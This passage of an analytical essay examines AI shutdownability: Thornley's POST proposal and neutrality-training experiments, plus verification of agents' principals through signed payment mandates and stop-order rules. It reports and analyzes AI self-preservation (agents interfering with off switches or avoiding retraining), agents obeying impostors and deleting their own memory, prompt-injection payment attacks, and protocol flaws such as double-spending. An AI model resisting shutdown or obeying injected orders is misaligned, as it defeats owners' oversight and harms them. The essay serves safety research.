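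If owners respond with narrow patches instead, the chain breaks at the fourth link and coherence doesn't increase. The patches can still weaken deference at the third link. An agent that has learned to distrust forged board minutes may also distrust real ones. Models trained to bargain for profit became less honest with their trading partners. Other patches, such as requiring the agent to ask before it buys anything, strengthen deference.

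Exploiters may rarely target agents' preferences, which fits the record so far. In that case, the argument that exploitation makes agents coherent, and therefore less willing to be corrected, fails at its first step. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Thornley's theorem doesn't assume any exploitation. If ordinary training gives an agent a strong tendency to finish its tasks, it may already prefer that its shutdown button stay unpressed, whether or not anyone has ever exploited it.

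Finally, Thornley and Petersen argue that agents can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. If so, exploitation gives their owners no reason to fill the gaps in those preferences. But a gap protects deference only if it is between running for a longer time and running for a shorter time. A shopkeeper that can't rank the lamp against the clock may still prefer a day of trading to a day switched off, and the theorem then applies to it in full.

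### Preferences only between lives of equal length

In his essay *The shutdown problem*, Thornley looks for preferences that keep an agent both useful and easy to shut down. He proposes "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from when it starts to when it shuts down. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths.

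A POST shopkeeper that will shut down on Friday would rather make $200 by then than $100. But it has no preference between shutting down on Friday with $100 and on Saturday with $500, or even $5 million. The lack of preference between the lamp and the clock ended once the trader had taken $4 from the till, but no improvement, however large, gives a POST agent a preference about when it shuts down.

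Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. A real agent seldom gets to choose its shutdown time outright, though, and mostly faces options that change the odds. Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, leads to a rule for such choices. If two options leave the same set of shutdown times possible, the agent compares them by

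score of an option = sum, over all possible shutdown times, of (expected value of the option if shutdown comes then)

This sum leaves out the probabilities of the shutdown times, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. Suppose the shopkeeper is equally likely to shut down after one day or two, and will have earned $10 or $20 by then. It can pay $1 to interfere with the switch and raise the chance of a second day to 90 percent. An ordinary agent that maximizes expected profit would make $15 by leaving the switch alone and 0.1 × $9 + 0.9 × $19 = $18 by interfering, so it interferes. The POST shopkeeper compares $10 + $20 = $30 with $9 + $19 = $28, so it leaves the switch alone.

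Such an agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect its chances of being shut down. Thornley remarks that POST agents' preferences are complete in deployment, presumably because nearly every real option leaves some chance of every shutdown time, and the rule can rank all such options. This partly answers Wentworth's objection that agents with gaps in their preferences end up acting like maximizers. A POST agent may well act like one, but what it maximizes gives it no reason to sacrifice anything to delay shutdown.

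This protection works only when interfering costs the agent money. If interfering is free, the two sums are equal and the agent might do it, and if interfering saves a dollar, the agent will do it. For example, an AI shopkeeper would cancel the phone line its owner uses to switch it off if that cut its bills.

Thornley's proposal also covers only shutdown, while Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility includes accepting changes to the agent. Training that gave the shopkeeper a new goal would make futures of every length worse by its current standards, so it might spend resources to avoid the training. Its owner would have to switch it off before retraining it.

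POST also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents. A reply posted under *Towards shutdownable agents*, a June 2026 report of experiments on the proposal, concedes this but adds that exact copies would be neutral too. Making capable copies that weren't neutral would probably require a separate training process. People would be likely to notice, because an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown also won't give anything up to hide what it is doing.

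### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to measure neutrality and a reward for training it. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, in bits:

neutrality = −(sum, over all lengths, of p × log2 p)

where p is the probability that the agent ends up with that length. With two lengths available, an even split scores 1, a 90/10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. A second measure, usefulness, is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

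During training, the agent faces the same situation many times in a row. It moves around a small grid collecting coins and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. On the i-th attempt, a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length. Say λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long life three times and the short one once. On the fifth attempt, a perfect long life earns 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9, and a perfect short one earns 0.9^(1 − 2) = 1.11. The less-used length pays better. Since the agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long life with more coins in it.

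The first experiments used simple agents and a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of layouts they hadn't seen. The agents scored 0.75 for neutrality with one standard training algorithm and 0.77 with another. An agent that split its choices about 79 to 21 everywhere would score 0.75. Agents trained on an ordinary reward scored 0.

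The neutral agents were also slightly more useful on the new grids, at 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64, although they had been less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting at random keeps an agent from memorizing its training examples. But the usefulness measure doesn't penalize an agent for choosing a short life with few coins.

The June report describes training two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written scenarios, each with a good and a bad option for a short life and for a long one. The researchers then tested whether the models would accept a lower score for each length of life in order to influence their shutdown. In every test scenario, doing so raised the model's expected score because it made a longer life more likely.

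| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality, in bits | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Scenarios where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The training had never shown the models a choice between different odds of shutdown, so they did generalize, but incompletely. A model that pays 30 percent of the time will almost certainly pay at least once in ten independent opportunities. Its owner could nearly eliminate the payments by making it always give its most likely answer, but the model would then stop choosing at random between short and long lives.

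Further tests suggest that Qwen learned roughly the intended rule. It was close to indifferent about influencing shutdown when doing so carried no penalty, and favored influencing it when that improved the score for each length. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score, which is a mistake under the formula, though an owner might prefer it.

### What neutrality costs

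Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The dodger forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly does its best for each length of life and ignores that it could live longer and do more.

In a grid where a short life yields 2 coins and a long one yields 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 and a neutral one averages 3. If the long life yields 100, the neutral agent averages 51. With ten lengths available and all the coins in the longest, it would lose nine-tenths of them on average. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for solving a problem whose severity nobody has established. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that counting total coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose a different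 measure because an agent that maximized the total would have to prefer longer lives.

Thornley can answer that the grids exaggerate the loss, because they let the agent choose its own lifespan. In a real shop the owner decides how long the agent runs. An owner who wants it to run until Christmas leaves it switched on, and until then it works as hard as any other agent. It mainly gives up the extra profit it could make by resisting shutdown, and the proposal is meant to prevent that resistance.

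This answers most of the objection, but some work involves staying on. A neutral shopkeeper might not pay a $5 hosting bill that keeps it running, even though its owner would want it to. The owner would have to take over such chores or set up automatic payments. Cullen and colleagues did not measure how much neutral agents achieve in total when shutdown is uncertain, leaving that to future work, so the reply still rests on theory.

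Benavoli and colleagues propose a different design that would avoid this loss. They give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's task, so no amount of profit can outweigh it. Until the instruction comes, the agent can pay its hosting bill and plan for next year. The absolute priority violates continuity, the one axiom without a known money pump, so the risk of exploitation is no reason to remove it. But an agent with such a priority may sacrifice any amount of profit for a tiny reduction in the risk of missing an instruction. Benavoli and colleagues also say that such priorities are hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

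### Exploiting an agent that won't pay to stay on

Neutrality protects an agent from blackmailers who threaten to make an early shutdown more likely. Suppose the shopkeeper earns a total of $10 if it shuts down after one day and $110 if it shuts down after two, and has a 90 percent chance of reaching the second day. Its expected profit is $100. A blackmailer threatens to cut that chance to 10 percent, which would reduce the expected profit to $20. An ordinary profit-maximizer that believed the threat would pay up to $80 to prevent this. A neutral agent would pay nothing, so the blackmailer would have no reason to threaten it.

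A trader can't make money by selling the agent more time before shutdown and then less, because the agent won't pay for either. Thornley relies on the agent making a plan and sticking to it to avoid other money pumps that exploit gaps in its preferences.

A rival shop could exploit the shopkeeper by paying it, though. Say the rival offers $1 for control of the off switch and will use it to cut the chance of a second day to 10 percent. For each shutdown time the shopkeeper is a dollar better off, with $11 instead of $10 or $111 instead of $110. It therefore accepts under Thornley's rule, and its expected profit falls from $100 to 0.9 × $11 + 0.1 × $111 = $21, which costs its owner $79 in expectation. The shopkeeper is better off by its own standards, so this isn't a money pump. The rival could also get the shopkeeper shut down without paying it, such as by forging an order, and the shopkeeper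 wouldn't spend any money to prevent that.

The owner can prevent the sale without giving up neutrality. The simplest way is to keep the switch out of the agent's reach, so that it has nothing to sell. The owner could also train the agent to treat outside control of the switch as a loss of, say, $50, no matter when shutdown happens. POST allows this because the preference is between lives of the same length. But the agent would have to recognize outside control in all its forms, and Thornley wanted to avoid depending on distinctions of that sort. To protect against sabotage, the owner could use a program that restarts the shopkeeper after any shutdown the owner didn't order, which would take much less work than retraining.

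Training on total profit threatens neutrality more than rivals do. The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained on an ordinary reward ended up with a neutrality of 0, and a neutral agent that later gets the same kind of training may well lose its neutrality too. Like other agents with gaps, it would not object to the change. The risk depends largely on what the training rewards. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained earned its reward one negotiation at a time, so it gained nothing by staying switched on longer. A developer who scores agents on a shop's profit over a whole year directly rewards them for staying on.

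Developers could in principle train for profit and neutrality together by comparing the agent's profit with what it could have earned in the time it ran. Cullen and colleagues note that a rough estimate of that amount is enough. But their method also has the agent repeat each situation, 32 times in their experiments, without remembering its earlier choices. This is easy to arrange in a simulated shop but impossible in a real one, because the agent's sales records would show how long it ran last time.

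## Verifying who gave an instruction

If an agent obeys its boss, anyone who can impersonate the boss can steal from it. Anthropic's staff briefly got a colleague made chief executive of the shop run by Claudius, an AI agent, this way. An owner can guard against this by having the agent defer only to principals whose identity can be checked. Training the agent to obey less would also make it harder to correct.

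### What a forged order costs

Suppose the lamp shop gains $10 whenever its agent obeys a genuine order and loses $1,000 whenever it obeys a forgery. If p is the probability that an order is genuine, the average result of obeying is

p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1,000

At p = 0.98 this is $9.80 − $20 = −$10.20, so the shop would do better if the agent ignored every order. At p = 0.9999 it is about $9.90. The shop breaks even when p is just over 0.99.

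This calculation treats p as fixed, but people forge more orders when each one can release more money. Suppose the shop limits each order to $1,000 and gets 98 genuine orders and 2 forged ones a month, and that the number of forgeries rises in proportion to the limit. If the owner raises the limit to $10,000, there will be 20 forgeries a month, p will fall from 98 to 83 percent, and the monthly loss will rise from $2,000 to $200,000. If the owner lowers the limit to $100 instead, the loss will average $20 a month. An owner can therefore protect an obedient agent by limiting how much each order can release, as well as by making orders harder to forge.

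### From a signature to a spending limit

In research, *authenticated delegation* means giving an AI agent a task in a way that outsiders can check. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for what it is doing. The same tools let an agent verify its owner's identity.

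Digital signatures offer a way to check who gave an order. The owner has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. The owner's device combines an order with the private key to produce a signature, which anyone can test with the public key. If someone changes a single character of the order, the test fails. Without the private key, producing a valid signature is practically impossible.

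Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, applies this to shopping. Its signed permissions are called mandates, with one for the goods and another for the payment. Suppose the owner of the lamp shop is going away and wants the agent to restock on bulbs. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts the limits: bulbs only, from the usual wholesaler, for at most $200, by Friday.
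2. The owner reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and signs. The result is an "open" mandate, because it doesn't yet name a particular purchase. It contains the agent's own public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.
3. The wholesaler prepares and signs a bill for $60 of bulbs.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that bill. The mandate includes a hash of the bill, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the bill.
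5. The wholesaler checks the bill against the owner's limits, and the company holding the shop's payment details checks the payment. The receipts and mandates can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

None of this depends on the agent's judgment. If a customer uses forged board minutes to persuade it to order a games console, the purchase fails because no mandate covers the console. AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checks, and its designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, lists among its requirements that each party do its own checks instead of trusting another party. But AP2 covers only purchases. To stop the agent from giving away a lamp already on the shelf, the shop would need its own safeguard, such as software that requires the owner's signature for any price below $12.

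A spending limit has to cover all purchases together, or an impostor could get around it by placing many small orders. Even then, if three $60 requests arrive at once against a $100 budget, software that checks the balance before recording any of them may approve all three. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) avoids this by reserving the money before issuing a permission that works only once.

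An expiry date limits the damage from a permission that someone steals or the owner forgets. AP2's designers recommend the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task.

When one agent delegates to another, there needs to be a rule that permissions can only shrink. If the shopkeeper passes $50 of its $200 to an agent that books deliveries, someone who fools the delivery agent should get at most $50. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that enforce this rule. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents.

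The owner may also want to cancel a permission before it expires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking an agent's authority also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Without this, the owner might have to stop each sub-agent separately. Shared sub-agents complicate this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains valid. That suits a delivery agent serving two shops, but an owner who wants the agent stopped completely must find every chain.

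Visa has published its own payment protocol, and OpenAI and Stripe have published one together. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, warns of a patchwork of incompatible systems with different levels of security.

### How developers rank principals

Developers also train models to give different people's instructions different weight. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude gives them trust in roughly that order, though users have some protections that operators can't remove. An operator can give users more trust, but never more than it has itself; the same limit applies to delegated permissions. The constitution also tells Claude to treat instructions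 in emails, search results and the output of its own sub-agents as information, not commands.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes a February 2025 version, which ranked the platform first, then developers, users and default guidelines, and had the model ignore untrusted data by default. The December 2025 version ranks root first, then system, developer and user, according to UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*. OpenAI sets a small number of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can.

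A ranking determines whose instruction takes priority, but applying it requires knowing who wrote each message. Claude infers this largely from where the message appears. Operators usually write in the system prompt, the instructions supplied before the conversation starts. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should trust that text no more than it trusts the user unless something verifies the source. This works well in a simple chat, where the software separates operator and user messages, but less well in a group channel where the owner, customers and other agents all write to the same agent.

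### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in that position. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to get six agents to misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, could run commands on their own virtual machines, and used Discord to talk to their owners and to strangers.

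The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number, but sent the whole email containing it, uncensored, when asked for the email.

In another test, a researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. But in a new private channel, it had no record of that conversation and accepted the impostor. It prepared to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and allowed a change in who had administrative access. Putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would help on Discord, though an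 agent that works across many services may have no such ID.

Two agents made nearly the opposite mistake. A researcher posing as their owner emailed them and said a hacker had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents were right to refuse, but they confirmed their suspicion by asking the Discord account the email said was compromised. They also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered. If the story had been true, the real owner would have had no way to regain control.

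One episode suggests that the agents' problem was giving too much weight to people other than their owners, not deferring to their owners. A researcher used an agent's real privacy mistake to pressure it into deleting records and agreeing to leave its own server. When its owner stepped in and told the agent that the server belonged to it, the agent immediately agreed to stay.

The study was a search for failures and did not measure how common they are. The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own instructions, so a more careful setup would probably have prevented some of the damage. But Shapira and colleagues think part of the problem is built in, because a model that receives both instructions and data as text can't reliably verify who gave an instruction by reading it. If they are right, other software has to verify the source, either before a message reaches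 the model or before the model's action takes effect.

### Flaws in the protocols themselves

Verification outside the model is only as reliable as the code that does it. In July, *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reported 33 flaws in three platforms. Fourteen were in AP2's reference implementation, the sample code that shows developers how to build the protocol. Three of the 14 affect only the Python version, eight occur in both reference versions, and three come from the AP2 specification, so switching from Python to the other version would still leave 11.

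Several of these flaws undermine the protections described above. In one, the code doesn't check whether a payment token has been revoked, so revoking it may have no effect. Another affects the budget calculation. A third lets two simultaneous requests use the same single-use token. In an experiment on this kind of flaw, two simultaneous processes spent the same money twice in 30 percent of trials when the gap between checking the token and marking it as used was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57 percent when the gap was 2 milliseconds.

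Louck calls such flaws structural because an attack on them works whichever model the agent runs on. A perfectly coherent agent would lose as much as one with circular preferences. Other attacks do depend on the model. When Louck planted a payment instruction in a marketplace listing, three cheap commercial models followed it in 99 to 100 percent of trials, while three others, including Claude 3 Haiku, never did. Better models can therefore resist attacks like this one, but fixing the structural flaws requires better protocols.

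Louck established most of the AP2 flaws by analyzing code rather than attacking a live payment service, which may have extra checks. He also built a gateway between agents and shops. In tests, it blocked the attacks it was designed for in four of the five structural classes without any change to the platforms. Flaws outside the web traffic it monitors need separate fixes.

### When the signature is valid and the order is bad

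Louck acknowledges that his gateway would accept a signature made with a stolen key. Even flawless code wouldn't fix this, because it can't distinguish the owner from a thief who has the owner's key. Spending limits and expiry dates contain the loss, and requiring a second person's signature for large orders would make one stolen key less useful.

A forger who can't imitate the owner may try to deceive the owner instead. For example, someone could convince the owner that the wholesaler has recalled the lamps, and so get the owner to sign an order to sell them for $5 each. This approach will probably become more attractive as agents get better at checking signatures. A trusted surface lets the owner see the terms clearly before approving them, but it doesn't protect an owner who has been misled about the reason for the sale.

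False information can also enter before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 enforces correct cryptography but doesn't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) traces part of this weakness to product descriptions. Merchants write them, the shopping agent uses them to choose what to buy, and the merchant then signs the cart, so a misleading description can influence the choice while every signature remains valid. If the owner's mandate specifies only bulbs for under $200, a box of bad bulbs at $199 satisfies it. A narrower mandate would exclude the bad bulbs but leave the agent less to decide.

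Attackers can turn an organization's trusted tools against it. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reports that they had spent months getting in, using fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) adds that an employee's computer was compromised. Checking who sent an order is little help when the order comes from a real employee's machine through the company's own software. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and canceled the affected engineers' credentials.

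The theft is good evidence that attackers can use trusted AI tools, but weaker evidence that those tools defer too much, because much of the attack was ordinary hacking.

### Orders to stop

Stop orders need a different standard of proof. Suppose a false stop order costs the shop $50 in lost sales, but ignoring a genuine one lets a malfunctioning agent do $5,000 of damage. Stopping is then the better choice whenever

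p × $5,000 > (1 − p) × $50

which is true if p is above about 1 percent. The order that risked $1,000 to gain $10 had to be more than 99 percent likely to be genuine.

Anthropic's constitution reflects this asymmetry. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to comply if Anthropic asks it to pause or stop, even if Claude disagrees, because this "null action" is rarely harmful. They require that the request genuinely come from Anthropic, but say Claude can be less wary of unverified messages that ask it to be more cautious. For example, if a user's message contains a supposed operator instruction not to curse, Claude can follow it, since it would follow the same instruction from the user.

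*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who issued it, and calls for clear authority and reliable authentication. A rival who could close the lamp shop with an anonymous message might send one every day, costing the shop $18,250 a year. Stopping can also do damage if the agent is halfway through paying the staff or is controlling a freezer.

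Demanding proof of who gave an instruction can be dangerous in an emergency. The owner may not have the key at hand, or a hacker may control the owner's account. The first person to notice the problem may be a customer with no authority.

A sensible compromise is to let almost anyone trigger a short pause that alerts the owner, wherever pausing is safe, but to require a signature for a lasting shutdown, deleting files, changing the agent's instructions or restarting it. Under this rule, the impostor on Discord could have paused the agent briefly but not erased its memory. If false alarms become frequent, a person should look into them, because an agent that learned to ignore them might also ignore a real one.

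The agent shouldn't be the only thing enforcing the stop. *The Law of Stop* argues that a stop has to rest on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around. Nvidia has designed hardware for this, called Sentry, which monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

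### Coherence and the misuse of authority

An agent can defer to verified principals and still satisfy all four axioms. If it decides whether to obey by comparing average gains and losses, it is calculating expected utility, with the signature as evidence about p. A signature check addresses only impersonation, so losses to impostors don't have to make agents more coherent or less deferential. Some developers may still train agents not to defer, because telling an agent to be suspicious is easier than managing keys.

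Verifying an order doesn't make an agent defer to it, though. An agent that obeys only because its owner's orders usually turn out well will disobey even a correctly signed order when it is confident that it knows better. Thornley's theorem also implies that an agent that prefers to keep running may have reason to interfere with its off switch. It could do so by demanding unusually strong proof that an order to stop is genuine, which is another reason to keep the switch outside its control.

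Verifying a signature also doesn't establish whether an order is right. An agent that outsiders can't hijack is a more dependable tool for an owner who wants to cheat customers. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in its Model Spec that a model can do harm by following instructions, and instructs it to refuse or give a safer answer in certain categories. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

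Such refusals need not make an agent harder to stop. An agent can consistently refuse to carry out a fraud and accept being switched off, because both only require it to do nothing. But a dishonest owner can switch it off and replace it with an agent that will carry out the fraud.

Sometimes the rightful principal is also unclear. Two partners may quarrel over the shop, or a dismissed manager may still have a working key. The protocol in *Provable Authority* handles the manager's case by checking each order against an up-to-date record of who holds what authority in the organization. It can't settle the partners' quarrel, because somebody has to decide what goes into the record, and that person then controls the agent.
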